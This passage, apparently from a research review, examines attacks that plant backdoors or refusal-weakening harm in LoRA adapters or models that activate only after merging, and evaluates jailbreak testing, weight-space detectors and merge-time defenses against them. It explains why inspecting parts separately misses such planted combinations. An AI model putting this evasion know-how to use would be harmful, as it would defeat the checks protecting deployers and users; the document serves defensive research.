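Wang and colleagues say the defense against their attack is to check the merged model. Such a check works best when the model has broadly stopped refusing harmful requests. The planted combinations in *Colluding LoRA* and TrojanMerge answered most plain AdvBench requests, so a standard test would expose them even if the judge made many mistakes. To limit those mistakes, Ma and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if both Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier flagged it. This rule matched their hand labels on 84 of 100 replies. Llama Guard alone flagged far too many replies, with rates 10 to 40 points higher.

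A merged model can pass a safety test that uses plain requests and still be easy to jailbreak. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a mathematics adapter, looked about equally safe when Ma and colleagues sent plain requests. They then put each request into six public jailbreak templates and counted a success if any of them worked. The Qwen models answered 66% to 76% of the requests, and the Llama models answered 22% to 24%.

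A weakness of this kind may already exist in the base model rather than result from merging. Gemma 2 9B with a mathematics adapter answered 2% of plain requests but 60% with the jailbreak templates. Without the adapter, it answered 64% with the templates, so the base model was already about as vulnerable. Ma and colleagues also never added more than one update to a model, so their experiments can't show whether two sound parts become vulnerable when combined. A deployer could find out by running the same templates on the base model, the parts and the combination.

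Backdoors are much harder to find this way, because a list of plain harmful requests will almost certainly not contain the attacker's trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a behavioral test that sends an adapter many trial inputs and depends on some of them including words close to the unknown trigger. A longer list improves the odds, but the computation required grows in proportion to its length.

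A merged model can also be used in someone else's merge, so testing once may not be enough. Wang and colleagues call for security audits throughout the merging process.

### Inspecting weights without running the model

The most useful check for a repository would inspect an adapter's weights without running the model, because the repository could apply it to every upload. Researchers have tried three kinds of detector on components that become harmful only in combination, and none worked.

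*Colluding LoRA* reports two of these tests. SafeLoRA compares an adapter's weight update with a safety direction, computed from the difference between a safety-trained model and an unaligned version of it. An ordinary adapter scored highest and an openly harmful one lowest, with the two colluding adapters mostly in between. The differences were small, and a score that barely separates an openly harmful adapter from an ordinary one is unlikely to detect a subtler problem. The other detector, PEFTGuard, is a classifier trained on clean and backdoored adapters. It labeled both colluding adapters benign, but its training examples included nothing like them, so this doesn't show that a classifier trained on colluding pairs would also fail.

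Wang and colleagues ran existing backdoor detectors on models before and after merging. They report that even the detectors given the most information found nothing unusual in the models before merging. This is the most direct evidence that checking models separately can miss a backdoor that works only after a merge. The result is unsurprising, because none of the separate models had a working backdoor to detect.

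Other detectors have done far better, but on an easier problem. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for adapters that each contain a complete backdoor, such as one that makes the model write "HACKED" when its input contains a certain string. They broke each adapter's weight updates into separate directions and measured the strength of each. In poisoned adapters, more of the strength tended to lie in a single direction. A simple classifier using five such statistics for each of four matrices separated 50 clean adapters from 50 poisoned ones without error for each of three model families.

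The detector made no errors on 50 clean adapters, but its false alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8%, by the formula used earlier. In a repository of 10,000 adapters, that could mean 580 false alarms. The experiment also covered only attackers who don't know about the detector, and it included no combinations.

Studies disagree about which features of the weights reveal a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that simple measures of an update's size separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly. In the adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made, size was the weakest of the five statistics and, used alone, distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones only slightly better than chance. Each detector may have learned features particular to one laboratory's adapters rather than a general sign of a backdoor.

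Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, found stronger evidence of this. He made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, some of them trained to prefer harmful replies. A classifier made no errors on 11 adapters it had not seen, and its scores roughly tracked how often each adapter's model answered harmful requests. But it rated all the adapters built by a different method as healthier than any of the harmful adapters in its training data. This failure matters less in practice because those adapters made the model produce gibberish, which anyone running it would notice. Paul studied single adapters, so his results don't show whether the method could recognize a harmful pair.

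*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that the performance of detectors with high scores on standard benchmarks depended heavily on how intensely the attacker had trained the model. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, presents a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. The company's summary of the method does not mention harm that appears only when adapters or models are combined.

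The mathematics also gives reason to doubt that inspecting parts separately is enough. As shown earlier, the interaction between updates a and b is roughly aᵀHb, where H depends on the base model and the request. A detector that examines only a cannot calculate this because it lacks b. A detector given both files could do better, but Zhu and colleagues tried to predict the interaction from the updates' weights and failed. For now, running the combined model is the more reliable check.

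### Defenses that act during the merge

Some methods are designed to keep a model safe during merging. Hammoud and colleagues' method searches for merge coefficients that give good results on both ordinary tasks and safety data. Li and colleagues tried it on their altered models and concluded that TrojanMerge is resilient to it. As described earlier, the search in that test gave nearly all the weight to one model.

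That result supports a narrower claim than resilience. If one model has all the weight, the merged model is the same as that model, and each altered model alone answered far fewer harmful requests than the balanced merges did. The search therefore probably avoided most of the harm, although even a small share of the second model could have caused some harm. Li and colleagues don't report the harmful response rate of the model that the search produced, which readers would need to judge the defense.

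The method failed to produce what its user wanted, a model with the skills of both parts. But its safety data penalized balanced merges, so the search moved away from them, in effect testing combinations and rejecting the dangerous ones. A user who saw it discard one of two supposedly compatible models would have a reason to investigate. Running the same search on the unaltered originals would show how strong this warning is. If the search also discards one of those harmless models, then discarding a model is weak evidence of danger. The method would probably not protect against a hidden trigger, because the safety data would not contain it.

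Another group of defenses removes the part of each update that seems to affect refusal. Ma and colleagues cite a 2025 method that masks the parameters most sensitive to safety, and they built their own version, SubSafe-Merge. They compared a chat model with a public copy from which someone had removed the refusal direction, and used the difference to identify a small safety subspace, a set of directions in the weights that refusal depends on. Their merge is

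θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁P(τ₁) + λ₂P(τ₂) + …

where P deletes whatever portion of an update lies in that subspace. Because P(a + b) = P(a) + P(b), small losses can't build up inside the subspace, no matter how many parts someone merges. Updates can still weaken refusal from outside it, separately or by interacting.

SubSafe-Merge worked on the kind of harm it was designed for. Adding an update from an uncensored model raised Qwen's harmful response rate on HarmBench from 19.5% to 46.0%, and the method lowered it to 18.2% with no loss in mathematics performance. It failed on a model whose refusals had been removed by ordinary further training. That model answered 63% of the requests on its own, yet only 0.1% of its update, measured by squared length, lay in the safety subspace, about the same as for a harmless mathematics adapter. Merging it produced a harmful response rate of 47%, which SubSafe-Merge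 lowered only to 45%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that sending requests to the suspect model is a more sensitive check than measuring its overlap with the subspace. They did not test planted pairs.

Methods aimed at backdoors add or subtract a whole weight update. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) treats a backdoor as a weight update. It defends a merge by subtracting an update that carries a deliberately injected backdoor, and it reports that this helps even when the real backdoor is unknown. The experiments used image models. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) trains an update that counteracts backdoors and adds it to the merge. Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, the training uses artificial inputs meant to activate the same internal features as the trigger. One aim is to keep the model safe at every strength of the added update, which would help a user who adjusts coefficients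 later.

*From Parameters to Feature Space* assumes that some of the parts already contain a backdoor, but in MergeBackdoor none of them does. Both defenses act on the merged weights, where MergeBackdoor's backdoor does exist, so they might still work against it. However, there seems to be no published test of either defense on parts whose backdoor appears only after merging.
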